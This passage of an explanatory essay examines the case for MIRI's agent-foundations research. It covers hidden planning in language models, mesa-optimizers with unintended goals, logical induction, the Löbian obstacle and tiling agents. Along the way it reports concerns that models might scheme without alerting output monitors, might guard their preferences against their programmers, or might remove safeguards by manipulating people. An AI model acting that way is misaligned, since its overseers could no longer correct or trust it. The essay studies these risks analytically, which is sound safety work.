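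*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared three families of models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the larger models, Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme from the model's state at the end of the first line. They then replaced that state with one from a poem with a different rhyme. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, this changed the second line to the new rhyme in up to 63 per cent of samples. It had almost no effect in any other model, even where the rhyme could be read from the state. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that Gemma-2-2B, a smaller relative, improvises on a rhyming task for which Claude plans.

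Two models can evidently write equally good rhymes when only one of them has planned, and a researcher can find what looks like a plan in a model that doesn't use it. Neither an AI's behaviour nor a simple probe is therefore enough to show whether it is doing hidden consequentialist reasoning. These results also have limited bearing on pivotal-act systems, because none of the models is one, and choosing a word one line ahead is very different from making the years-long plans Taylor had in mind.

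Many language models also reason in written steps, which fit neither of Taylor's categories well because a developer can follow the steps without understanding the computation that produces them. One reason Hanna and Ameisen give for caring about unwritten planning is that it could let a model scheme without alerting whoever monitors its output.

### Where the goal would come from

The claim that opaque reasoning comes with a random goal draws on an idea in Arbital's *Optimization daemons*, which probably dates from 2016, according to LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons*. A "daemon" is an optimiser that arises inside something else under heavy optimisation. For example, natural selection shaped DNA for reproduction and in one case produced brains, which plan for themselves. What brains wanted used to go along with having descendants, but the two diverged once people could do much more.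 The fear is that an AI, while heavily optimising some internal part of itself, could likewise produce a planner with aims of its own, even though developers trained the AI to do particular things.

Cotton-Barratt was drawn to the obvious objection that selection should constrain a planner's goal, often to something reasonable, because a planner with a useless goal would do badly in training. The Solomonoff example made him less sure. The reply he received was that very different final goals call for the same behaviour along the way. A planner whose goal is unrelated to its task may still do the task well if that is how it survives or gains influence, so selection on behaviour cannot distinguish it from a planner that shares its makers' goal. One concession in the reply was that an agent's goals might match its task if its reproductive success depended directly on performance.

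Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave a more exact version. They call a trained network a mesa-optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training rewards the network for performance on a "base objective", but the network's search uses its "mesa-objective", which nobody wrote down. In their example, an agent learns to reach the door in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to go to doors or to go to red things, and its training score is the same either way. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, it may navigate competently to the furniture.

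Hubinger and colleagues say a mesa-optimizer is the neural network itself, running a certain kind of algorithm, and warn against picturing it as a small agent inside the network. They also say developers might avoid the problem by preventing such networks from arising, though the conditions that produce them were very poorly understood in 2019.

On this account, the AI learns a goal that agreed with the intended one in every case tested during training, rather than a random goal. This weakens Taylor's fourth step, because the learned goal might be close enough to the intended one to do no harm. Paul Christiano has argued that animal breeding is a better comparison than natural selection. Breeders select deliberately for temperament, and people bred for friendliness might well turn out friendly.

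That reply is harder to defend for a pivotal act. The developers cannot rehearse the act, so the AI would do its one important job in circumstances unlike any in which they had tested its goal. Breeding, by contrast, gives confidence about animals that live much as their parents did.

There is no established method for attributing goals to AI agents, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes. In its case study, a language model moves around a grid towards a target. The model's internal state contains a rough map with its own position and the target's, and its moves broadly fit that map. Researchers can therefore recover something like a goal when they set the task themselves and know what to look for, but Taylor's worry is about goals nobody has thought to look for. *ParaScopes* (2025) cites research by Marks and colleagues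 on "hidden goals" as evidence that models can represent goal states which guide what they write, so the worry deserves to be taken seriously.

Developers and critics now agree that the goals of AI models are messy. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, rejects the idea of an AI fixed on one coherent, narrow goal, and says his company's researchers have found models to be "vastly more psychologically complex". In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares also expect current methods to produce a tangle of strange drives that happen to earn reward in training. Amodei treats this complexity as evidence against the old argument that AI would seek power. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI with such drives, given enough power, would most want a world containing almost nothing that people value. Evidence about the drives of present models does little to settle this disagreement,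 because Amodei is describing his company's models at their present abilities, while Yudkowsky and Soares are making a prediction about much stronger ones.

### Aligning the system as it comes

In his own programme, Christiano accepts that good reasoning may end up in a messy subsystem and tries to align it there. As Taylor described it, he looked for ways to take any source of AI capability, including gradient descent, and turn it into an equally capable AI that does what people want. Where he failed, he wanted to find the fundamental obstruction. Safety researchers are a small part of the field and should not expect to find a better route to capability than everyone else, so they need to be able to use the existing one. His methods rely on human oversight of the AI's training.

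Taylor was somewhat optimistic about this. She thought that if it failed, the likely reason would be that finding one good AI system is far easier than converting every bad one. Rice and Manheim later used the same distinction, between "there exists" and "for all", to sort the arguments for HRAD. It favours MIRI here because a pivotal act takes only one AI. Wei Dai was more pessimistic about both approaches. He doubted that research would turn up a fundamental obstruction, but expected aligned systems to take more time and resources to build than unaligned ones, for many messy reasons. For a project racing to perform a pivotal act, that would be nearly as bad as a fundamental obstruction.

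If Christiano's approach works, a pivotal-act AI can be safe even if its reasoning is opaque, and the case for understanding that reasoning beforehand is much weaker.

### MIRI's topics and the small task AGI

Taylor conceded that even if developers need to find a core of good reasoning and build AI around it, nobody had cleanly argued that decision theory and MIRI's other topics were the way to find it. Someone could instead study how to train reinforcement learners that plan with a model of the world. She attributed the focus on problems like decision theory mostly to intuitions that were hard to argue for explicitly. Five years later, Rice and Manheim wrote that it was still vague how, specifically, this research helps with alignment. A reader can therefore accept all five steps without being convinced that anyone needed a theory of logical uncertainty.

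She also found it unclear how a task AGI fits into the argument. Ideally, its designers would need to understand fewer aspects of good reasoning and might avoid some decision-theoretic problems. Its subsystems might also be too small to develop good consequentialist reasoning by themselves.

Arbital lists four conditions, at least one of which should hold wherever an AI applies optimisation. The first is that the optimisation is known to be too weak to produce a daemon. The second is that the thing being optimised is too simple to contain one, as with a three-layer network without feedback loops. The third is that the AI understands the danger well enough to avoid creating other reasoners, and the fourth is that it creates only reasoners that share its goals and all its safety properties. Keeping the subsystems small can meet one of the first two conditions, and neither of those obviously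 requires a theory of ideal reasoning.

Relying on a network's small size for safety requires knowing how small is small enough. The Sokoban network is a discouraging example because it fits its plans into a few dozen channels. It only plans in Sokoban, so it may be harmless at that size, but planning itself doesn't seem to need a large network.

If a pivotal act takes good planning and the subsystems are too small to do it, then either people or the top level must do it. Leaving it to people brings back the drawbacks of the tool proposal, while leaving it to the top level means that the designers have to understand how their machine plans, which is where Taylor's argument started. A task AGI could perhaps use a simpler planner than a sovereign would need, and Taylor suggested that it might skip some of decision theory, for example. She did not say the same of logical uncertainty, which Soares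 expected any realistic reasoner to face.

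## Logical uncertainty and logical induction

Someone with a formula for pi has all the information needed to find its 87,653rd decimal digit, but until she does the calculation, 10 per cent seems a sensible probability that the digit is a 7. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses this example to show that ordinary probability theory rules out that probability.

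The trouble comes from the rule that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is a 7. This follows from arithmetic alone, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. She must then be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit isn't a 7, she must be certain that it isn't, by the same reasoning. Either way, she can't give it a probability of 10 per cent. The theory describes someone who has already drawn every conclusion that follows from what she knows, a property philosophers call logical omniscience.

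She can find the digit just by thinking for longer, whereas she would have to look at a coin to learn how it landed. Bayes' theorem is a rule for changing her mind after she looks, and it doesn't cover changes that come from thinking alone.

An obvious repair is to apply the rule about implication only after someone has proved the implication. The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed something like this in 1967. But this does not settle what probability to give a statement when people suspect a connection but have not proved it. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between prime numbers, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to put more trust in the twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, but they could not use probability theory to work out how much more.

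### A market in mathematical statements

A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. Defenders of probability theory often argue that a rational person should follow its rules because a bookmaker can sell a Dutch book to anybody whose probabilities break them. But a bookmaker who has calculated a digit of pi can also take money from anybody who hasn't, and people don't have time to do every such calculation. Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI kept the betting argument but limited the bookmaker's computing power.

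"Logical Induction" describes an imaginary market. For every sentence φ in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, there is a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price on day n, P_n(φ), represents a reasoner's probability that φ is true. A "deductive process" publishes more and more theorems over time, much as mathematicians might add machine-checked proofs to a public database. The reasoner has to set good prices before the proofs arrive.

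A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy for each day. The strategy is a rule for turning the prices so far into orders to buy and sell. The trader is efficiently computable if the time it takes on day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same idea, notes that this limit isn't crucial. A stricter limit would give a less intelligent reasoner that runs faster.

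The definition also needs a way to value shares in sentences that nobody has proved or refuted. A world is an assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it respects the meanings of words such as "and" and "not" and makes every theorem published so far true. Let T_i be the trader's order on day i, including the cash it pays or receives, and let W(T) be the value of the holdings T in world W. The trader exploits the market if the set of values

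W(T_1 + T_2 + … + T_n), for every day n and every world W plausible on day n,

has a lower bound but no upper bound. Such a trader risks a limited amount of money and can gain an unlimited amount. The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market, and a market that meets it is a logical inductor.

Under this definition, a trader can profit from sentences that are never proved or disproved. Suppose "φ or ψ" is provable but neither φ nor ψ is. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten of ψ at 30 cents each, for $5 in all. Once "φ or ψ" is proved, the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world. If the prices never changed, the trader could repeat the purchase forever, so a logical inductor's prices for φ and ψ must eventually add up to about $1 or more.

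### Betting on the digits of pi

The digits of pi show how the criterion produces a sensible probability. The digits must be very distant, because traders get more computing time each day and could otherwise work them out. For day n, Garrabrant and colleagues use the digit whose position is given by the Ackermann function, which grows too fast for any efficient trader to keep up by direct calculation. The example depends on two assumptions, that there is no shortcut and that one in ten of these digits is a 7.

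If the market prices "this digit is a 7" at $0.50 every day, a trader who sells 100 of these shares receives $50. About ten of the digits turn out to be 7s, so the trader pays out about $10 and keeps about $40, an average gain of about $0.40 per share.

Selling a share every day wouldn't count as exploitation, however, because the trader's possible loss would have no limit. Each new digit takes longer to calculate than the one before, so unsettled shares would pile up. In one plausible world, all the unsettled digits are 7s and the trader loses 50 cents on every unsettled share.

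A more patient trader sells one share, waits until someone has calculated the digit, and only then sells another. It gains 50 cents on nine sales out of ten and loses 50 cents on the other. It may fall behind at first through bad luck, but its losses are bounded and its total eventually grows without limit, so it exploits the market.

A logical inductor therefore can't keep the price at 0.50, or even return to it infinitely often, since the trader could sell on just those days. The same argument applies to a price that stays at 0.11, and a trader who buys would exploit a price that stays at 0.09. The day-n price of the statement about that day's digit therefore has to approach 0.10 as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this for any sequence of statements that looks random to the traders, meaning that no strategy available to them picks out a subsequence in which the statements are true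 more or less often. The price of each statement still goes to 0 or 1 eventually, after its digit has been calculated.

### What else follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that people have wanted from a reasoner under logical uncertainty. They designed their algorithm so that a computer can run it and nobody can exploit it in practice. Those are two of the 17, and ten more follow from them, which is good evidence that the logical induction criterion captures something about sound reasoning.

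Most of the proofs, like the argument about pi, show that some trader could get rich if the market lacked the property. For example, if a sentence's price kept swinging between two levels, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, so the price must settle to a limit. The limiting prices obey the laws of probability. A sentence that can be neither proved nor refuted gets a limiting probability strictly between 0 and 1.

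These results describe beliefs after endless time to think, so they are of limited use to anyone who has to act. A result called provability induction covers beliefs formed before proofs are found. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no proof covers every input at once, and the program takes longer and longer to run as the input n grows. For each n, the sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down but can be proved only by running the program. A logical inductor still learns the pattern. P_n, the probability it assigns on day n, approaches 1 for the nth sentence as n grows, even if the program won't finish running on that input until long after day n.

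Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with G. H. Hardy's experience of Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced remarkable formulas, often without rigorous proofs. After verifying enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one before checking it.

A logical inductor also learns how statements constrain each other. If exactly three statements in each group of seven are true, but it's hard to tell which, the probabilities it assigns to the seven will eventually add up to about 3. The inductor also comes to treat its later probabilities as more reliable than its current ones, which is relevant to reflective stability.

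Logical induction made progress on the 2014 agenda. Soares and Fallenstein had asked for a reasonable starting distribution over logical sentences that a limited reasoner could approximate. Marcus Hutter and colleagues had proposed an attractive one in 2013, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that no computer could approximate it. A computer can approximate a logical inductor's limiting beliefs by running it for longer. However, a logical inductor may never become certain of some true generalisation, even though it comes to accept every instance. No computable method can guarantee such certainty and also have consistent beliefs in the limit.

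### How the algorithm works

The algorithm simulates a large number of traders and then finds prices at which they can't make money. It lists every pair of a computer program and a polynomial time limit, so every efficiently computable trader appears somewhere on the list. It runs each program for the time allowed and ignores the program on any day when it fails to return a valid strategy.

Next, a routine called Budgeter scales down a trader's orders so that the trader can't lose more than a given budget of b dollars in any plausible world. If the trader has already lost that much in some plausible world, Budgeter sets its orders to zero.

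TradingFirm combines copies of every trader, one for each whole-dollar budget, into one big trader. It multiplies the orders of trader k with budget b by 2^(−k−b), and on day n it uses only the first n traders. Together, the copies can lose at most $2, the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over every k and b. If any single trader could exploit the market, the big trader could too, because that trader's scaled-down profits would have no limit and the other copies could lose only $2 in total.

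The remaining step is to find prices that defeat the big trader, which looks circular because the trader's orders depend on the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, according to which any continuous way of moving the points of a solid cube around inside the cube leaves at least one point where it was. Each point of the cube stands for a list of prices between 0 and 1. The rule for moving the points raises each price by the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices, or lowers it by the number the trader would sell, keeping it between 0 and 1.

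At a fixed point, the big trader buys only shares that already cost $1 and sells only shares that already cost nothing, so it can't profit. The fixed point may involve irrational numbers, so a routine called MarketMaker searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices at which the big trader's profit on day n is at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world. Its total profit stays below $1, so neither it nor any trader it contains exploits the market.

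This argument works only if the traders' orders change continuously with the prices. A sentence can refer to its own price, as in "this sentence is true if and only if its price is below 50 cents". Everyone should buy it below 50 cents, because it is then true, and sell it at 50 cents or more, because it is then false. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would leave the market with no workable price. If its orders have to change gradually, it neither buys nor sells at some price between those two ranges.

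### Limits that matter for a single task

"Logical Induction" calls its algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm simulates a growing collection of programs and finds prices by brute-force search. The paper gives no definite running time, which depends on the order in which the algorithm tries traders and fractions.

A faster computer wouldn't remove the other limits. The guarantees for logical inductors are about infinitely many days, and there is no general way to calculate how long a provable sentence's price will take to settle close to 1. If there were, one could decide whether any given sentence is provable by waiting that long and checking its price, but no algorithm can decide this for arithmetic.

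Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor after its prices are changed on any finite number of days. Their example is to set every price to zero on day 23. No finite record of a system's probabilities, however bad, could therefore show that the system fails the criterion, so an engineer can't use the criterion as it stands to test an AI.

The logical induction criterion is especially awkward for a pivotal act because the people who order one care about a few decisions made in a particular month, and the criterion allows all of those to be wrong. They would need a theory with guarantees about a limited number of decisions made with a known amount of computation.

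A logical inductor also doesn't prioritize some sentences over others. Its theorems cover every sentence in the language, while someone planning an engineering project needs good probabilities for the few that affect the plan. A commenter on *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* made a related complaint about formal work on AI in general, arguing that an AI shouldn't put as much effort into choosing a brand of oil for its bearings as into deciding what counts as a human being, and that deciding how to divide its effort takes effort too.

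### The case that designers need the theory

The argument that safe AI requires a theory of logical uncertainty starts from Soares's premise that any realistic reasoner is logically uncertain, which is very hard to deny. Soares and Fallenstein's examples include uncertainty about the consequences of a plan, the effects of running some software and the implications of an observation. A task AGI would have to consider all of these even if its only job were to design one machine, and it still wouldn't have time to work out everything that follows from what it knows.

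The next step in the argument is that such an AI must handle this uncertainty well, because if it is far too confident that a design has no dangerous side effects, harmless goals won't prevent an accident. This also seems right, although a team could reduce the danger by having people or separate programs check the AI's conclusions.

The argument then requires the AI's makers to have a theory of what it means to handle the uncertainty well. Soares and Fallenstein think that without one, the makers can't say what they are trying to build or explain why a practical shortcut should work outside the tests. The main alternative is to rely on the AI's track record. The makers would collect its predictions, wait for the answers, and check whether the things it rated 80 per cent likely happened about 80 per cent of the time.

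Garrabrant and colleagues describe a case in which a track record is misleading. Statements come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and every statement in a cluster is true if one distant digit of pi is even and false if it is odd. A reasoner who can't predict the digits should give each statement 50 per cent, but its record will look dreadful after a cluster of a billion true statements. Conversely, a reasoner can improve its score by giving 80 per cent to statements it knows are true, to make up for bad guesses elsewhere. Judging an AI by its record therefore requires knowing which errors are independent and what kind of bias to look for, and theory helps with both.

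This supports having some theory, but it doesn't show that developers need logical induction specifically. Soares thought a good formal model of rational belief under logical uncertainty would probably be useful in the way that Bayesian justifications are useful in machine learning. An engineer can find such a justification helpful and still be able to work safely without it.

Soares and Fallenstein also argue that other parts of their agenda depend on a theory of logical uncertainty. Game theory, Bayesian networks and standard probability theory all assume logical omniscience. A theory of how an agent learns about a world that contains it, or of what would have happened had it acted differently, seems to need a framework without that assumption. But this makes a theory of logical uncertainty necessary for a pivotal act only if the act also requires those theories of learning and counterfactuals.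 Soares and Fallenstein also admit that it isn't clear how far probabilities on logical sentences capture the reasoning of a realistic agent.

### Tree search and machine mathematics

The most straightforward objection is Jessica Taylor's observation that tree search already deals with part of the problem. Go has no dice or hidden pieces. The rules and the board position determine who would win with perfect play, so all of AlphaGo's uncertainty about the winner is logical. Its search also selects what to compute by concentrating on promising moves, a useful ability that a logical inductor lacks.

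Go is an unusually easy case, though, because the program knows the rules exactly and its developers can have it play as many games as they like and count the wins. Developers can't rehearse a pivotal act like this, so they would need another way to tell whether their AI handled its uncertainty well enough.

Dewey suggested that MIRI's research might help explain how systems like AlphaGo could fail. This would be a fair test of the research, since using the theory to find an unexpected weakness in an existing program would show its value for safety without anyone having to build an AGI first.

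Language models that do mathematics support a broader version of Taylor's objection. A model attempting a hard problem has to guess which approach will work before it has a proof, and developers have trained models to do this without building in a logical inductor. As these models improve, it becomes harder to argue that an AI must implement MIRI's theory to be capable. Soares never argued this, since his worry was about alignment.

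Success in mathematics is also only weak evidence that a system's judgement is safe to rely on elsewhere. When a model guesses wrongly that a lemma is true, it wastes time and fails to find a proof. If it claims to have found one, a person or a proof checker can look for the mistake. But a wrong guess about the effects of releasing a new machine may cause harm before anyone can check it. A system could also be excellent at judging what follows from what while pursuing a goal its makers never intended.

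### Whether a logical inductor would be reliable

Paul Christiano raised a different objection in a comment on Dewey's essay, saying that logical inductors have reliability problems much like those of machine learning. If so, a team could overcome every practical obstacle to running one and still not have an AI it could trust.

The algorithm's construction suggests how this could happen. The traders are arbitrary programs that nobody needs to understand. One might make money by correctly predicting a certain kind of statement for a thousand days, then bet badly the next day, when the circumstances are new. It would lose money and, in time, some of its influence on the market's prices. This is enough to satisfy the criterion, but the AI might already have acted on the bad price. A neural network that performs well in training and fails in unfamiliar conditions poses much the same problem for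 its developers.

Christiano thought that people working on MIRI's approach could try to look inside the opaque hypotheses, or find out which features lead to disastrous failures and exclude hypotheses that have them. Both ideas would probably help with machine learning too. People working on MIRI's approach could also borrow techniques from machine learning, such as adversarial training, in which developers train a system on cases chosen to make it fail, or having the system act only when several models agree. He concluded that researchers had good reason to work on the difficulties common to both approaches rather than on problems such as logical uncertainty.

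The reply, apparently from Wei Dai, was that Solomonoff induction, an older theory of prediction, is probably the wrong ideal because simulated beings might supply false predictions in it. He wanted to replace it with a better definition of good induction rather than add safeguards, just as he had looked for a new decision theory when the standard one gave bad answers.

The reply gives a reason to continue the research but weakens the claim that safety depended on the results MIRI had in 2016. If Dai's point extends to logical induction, as Christiano's comparison implies, a team that wanted to build on a sound theory of logical uncertainty would still have lacked one. Dewey thought it unlikely but possible that even an AI that learns from people how to reason would need such a theory to be reliable.

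## Reflective stability: Vingean reflection and tiling agents

Vingean reflection is an AI's reasoning about a smarter AI. Soares and Fallenstein put it on their list because they expected people to write a generally intelligent system first and let it create a superintelligence or grow into one. How the superintelligence turned out would then depend on how well the original system judged its own improvements.

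An AI that is deciding whether to build a smarter one can't check what the new AI would do in every situation, because if it could, the new AI wouldn't be smarter. It has to judge from more general facts, such as what the new AI is trying to achieve and how it makes decisions. Soares and Fallenstein compare a military drone with an AI general. Engineers could use existing methods to verify that the drone obeys its rules of engagement, but a general that runs a whole war will come up with strategies that nobody has checked.

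Tiling is a pattern across generations of agents. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) models agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor. Reflective stability concerns whether a single agent wants to stay as it is.

An agent can have one of these properties without the others. An agent that will face only a handful of situations can tile without Vingean reflection, because it can check what a copy would do in each. Another agent can reason well about a smarter successor, conclude that the successor is untrustworthy, and refuse to build it.

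An agent can also be stable while pursuing a terrible goal. Soares and Fallenstein expect agents, by default, to protect whatever preferences they have, even from their own programmers. It is therefore hard for the makers of a task AGI to ensure both that its safety limits survive any changes it makes to itself and that it still lets people change it.

### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied agents that act only on proofs. Few people expect a practical AI to work this way, but Soares and Fallenstein thought it a good place to start. People already use formal logic to make extremely reliable software, such as autopilots, and an AI might want similar confidence before it rewrites itself.

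Let T be a formal theory (a set of axioms and rules of deduction) that includes basic arithmetic. The notation □φ stands for the statement "T proves φ", which T can itself express. A parent AI takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule, also using T.

The parent doesn't know what the successor will do. It knows only that the successor will have proved each of its actions safe. To approve the successor, the parent must therefore prove, for every action b that the successor might take,

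□(b is safe) → b is safe.

The parent already relies on T for its own decisions, but the logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T can prove □φ → φ only for statements φ that it also proves.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, according to which no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and add "φ is false" to T as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves that T doesn't prove φ, since otherwise φ would be true. It also proves that if T doesn't prove φ, then adding "φ is false" to T can't produce a contradiction. The enlarged theory therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Since adding "φ is false" to T leads to a contradiction, T proves φ.

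Let φ be "b is safe". If T proves what the parent needs for every action b, then T proves that every action the successor might take is safe, including the dangerous ones. The parent's approval would be worthless because it would cover any action. If T can also prove that some action is dangerous, T is inconsistent. So a parent with a sound theory can't approve a successor that relies on the same theory in this way. This is called the Löbian obstacle.

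Requiring an AI to prove that a change to itself is safe before making it doesn't solve the problem. The parent and the successor already follow that rule, and the problem arises when the parent has to approve the successor's future use of it. Limited computing power doesn't easily avoid the problem either, because a version of Löb's theorem holds for reasoners that can search only for proofs of limited length.

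### A chain of three

The parent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Let T₁ be T₀ plus every statement of the form "if T₀ proves φ, then φ", and let T₂ be T₁ plus every statement of the form "if T₁ proves φ, then φ".

An agent A₂ reasons in T₂ and is considering building A₁, which will act only on proofs in T₁. For every action b, T₂ has the axiom that if T₁ proves b safe, then b is safe, so A₂ can approve A₁. If A₁ wants to build A₀, which reasons in T₀, it can approve A₀ in the same way. No theory in the chain has such an axiom about its own proofs, so Löb's theorem is not an obstacle.

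But A₀ can't approve another agent that relies on T₀, so the chain ends there unless A₀ accepts a successor that relies on an even weaker theory. Each generation therefore reasons with weaker mathematics than its parent, which is the opposite of what self-improvement is meant to achieve.

The designers can delay the point at which the AI runs out of levels by starting it at a higher one, and this might be enough for a pivotal act. An AI that needs to rewrite itself ten times could start from T₁₀, and it is hard to believe that any engineering task would depend on the difference between T₁₀ and T₀. The solution looks worse if the AI uses up a level whenever it relies on its own later reasoning. Even an AI that never changes its code relies on its later reasoning each time it makes a plan that leaves some decisions for later.

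### Letting every generation use the same theory

Several researchers have looked for ways to avoid the loss of strength. One approach is Fallenstein's "parametric polymorphism", in which the number of levels is an unknown finite quantity inside the theory, and every generation can use the same theory.

James Payor gives a simpler example in *Working through a small tiling result* (2025). Someone either offers a program some chocolate or shows it the source code of another program and asks whether it accepts that program as its successor. The makers want the program and all its successors to take the chocolate. A program counts as good if it takes the chocolate and so does every program in any line of successors it could start. The obvious design is a program that accepts a successor only after proving it good. Because of Löb's theorem, this program can't accept a copy of itself.

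Payor redefines a good program as one that takes the chocolate and accepts only successors that T proves to be good in this same sense. The program can now approve a copy of itself, because the copy accepts a successor only when it has such a proof. The program no longer has to show that whatever T proves is true.

The makers still have to believe that T is sound to conclude from these proofs that anyone will take the chocolate. They may have good reason to believe it even though T can't prove it, which is encouraging for a team that wants assurance about its own AI. But Payor calls the repair brittle. For example, the program rejects a successor that relies on a proof that a proof exists. He adds that someone had proposed the same idea about 13 years earlier.

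### Replacing proof with probability

Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász replaced proof with probability. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced their result and described it as a "loophole" in a theorem of Alfred Tarski's. Tarski had shown that a sufficiently expressive language can't define truth for its own sentences, because it could then express "this sentence is not true", which can't consistently be called true or false.

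Christiano and the others considered a reasoner that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Their principle is that

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

So if the reasoner's probability for φ lies strictly between two fractions a and b, the reasoner is certain that it does.

Take a sentence G which means "the probability of G is below 0.5". If the reasoner gave G less than 0.5, it would be certain that it had, and so certain that G is true. If it gave G more than 0.5, it would be certain that G is false. Both cases are contradictory, so it has to give G exactly 0.5. It avoids the paradox because the principle makes it certain that its probability is within any given margin of 0.5, such as between 0.499 and 0.501, but leaves it uncertain whether the probability is very slightly below 0.5.

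Yudkowsky, who credited Christiano with the idea, acknowledged in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* that the proof shows that such probabilities exist but not how to compute them. Soares and Fallenstein warned that many of the Gödelian obstacles also apply to early probabilistic logics, so switching to probability didn't by itself solve the problem.

Logical inductors are computable, and they acquire a kind of self-trust. A logical inductor eventually doesn't expect thinking longer to raise or lower its probability for a statement, on average. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* gives an example showing that this isn't enough for trust. Suppose a reasoner gives φ a probability of 0.5 and expects its future self to be certain about φ but wrong. Its expected future probability is still 0.5, so it expects no change on average, but it doesn't trust its future self.

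Garrabrant and colleagues therefore proved something stronger. Let P_n(φ) be the inductor's probability for φ on day n, and let m be a later day. Roughly speaking, when n is large,

P_n(φ given that P_m(φ) > p) is at least about p.

Given that it will later assign φ a probability above 95 per cent, the inductor assigns φ a probability of at least 95 per cent now, even if φ currently seems unlikely. Paradoxical sentences are a sensible exception. Suppose φ is the sentence "the inductor's probability for φ on day m will be below 0.5". Given that this probability will be exactly 0.5, the inductor assigns φ a probability near 0, but given only that it will be extremely close to 0.5, the inductor assigns φ a probability of about 0.5.

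This is an advance on the position in 2013, but it covers only beliefs, and only in the long run. It offers no guarantee about a specific successor that an AI is considering building at a given time.

### From trusted beliefs to trusted decisions

Sam Eisenstat proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that uses logical induction eventually stops expecting to gain by handing its next few choices over to another program. But the agent must be able to work out that program's choices in advance, which rules out the smarter successors that Vingean reflection is about. The agent also gets no feedback from actions it doesn't take, and it will rarely have rewritten its own code.

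In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that an agent trusts its later self if it would prefer not to modify that self when given the chance. They studied versions of updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to do what it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would be in.

Even agents of this kind sometimes have a reason to modify themselves. Suppose someone asks an agent to press a red or a green button, then erases its memory of the choice, tells it this is the second time, and asks it to choose again. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. An agent that decides one situation at a time may press red because it expects to press red the other time. It would do better to change itself into an agent that chooses a complete policy.

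Demski and colleagues proved that, under five assumptions, an agent that decides one situation at a time never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. One assumption is that there are no coordination problems like the one with the buttons. Another is that a self-modification can change only one of the agent's choices. A third is that the agent knows how good the result of its later decision will be without knowing what it will decide. They compare this to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found it, and admit that the assumption comes close to giving up on Vingean reflection.

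In an *understanding trust project update* from January 2026, Demski described a second paper as an incremental improvement. The earlier work treated self-modifications as a special class of actions that always work as intended. In the new paper, any action might, by the agent's own estimate, disrupt its computation. Demski and colleagues expected even the next round of results to be "woefully unrealistic". If a team had to prove that its AI would tile before using it, the team couldn't use the AI today and couldn't have in 2016.

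### What a task AGI would need

A task AGI doesn't obviously have to build anything smarter than itself. Arbital's entry on task AGI lists reflective stability as a problem, but it also describes a "known-algorithm AI", which modifies itself very little or not at all. Its algorithms and ways of representing the world stay mostly as its makers left them. If people make all the changes to the AI, it doesn't need a method for approving its successors.

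Even an AI that is banned from modifying itself must rely on its own later reasoning, since it can't plan every detail of a long engineering project in advance. This is a serious problem for an agent that acts only on proofs, but it seems much less serious for a practical one. A chess program, for example, chooses one move now and the next after its opponent replies, and programmers were able to write such programs without solving the Löbian obstacle.

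The AI may also write other programs. Suppose its operators tell it to paint a car pink with as few side effects as possible, and it writes a helper told only to get the car painted. The helper could ignore the limit on side effects, even though the AI never changed its own code. The limits therefore have to apply to whatever the AI creates, and the AI must be able to tell whether they do. People can check a simple helper with ordinary tests, but judging one that can make plans the AI didn't foresee requires Vingean reflection.

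The ban on self-modification could also fail. Demski and colleagues point out that an AI might remove its safeguards by manipulating people instead of editing its own code. They think the question of whether the AI would choose to keep its safeguards is worth asking even when its makers believe they have ruled out self-modification. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski calls self-trust the bottleneck for avoiding harmful self-modifications.

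A task AGI may nevertheless need less stability than a sovereign. In the comments on Arbital's entry, someone who is evidently Yudkowsky explains why people might stay involved with an AI that is superhumanly good at answering well-specified questions. Such an AI might go wrong if it had to reflect on itself and come up with all its own instructions, but its operators needn't ask it to. Its limits do need to hold throughout the job, in its helpers as well as in itself. The remaining dispute is whether its makers can ensure this without a theory of tiling.

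### Christiano's critique

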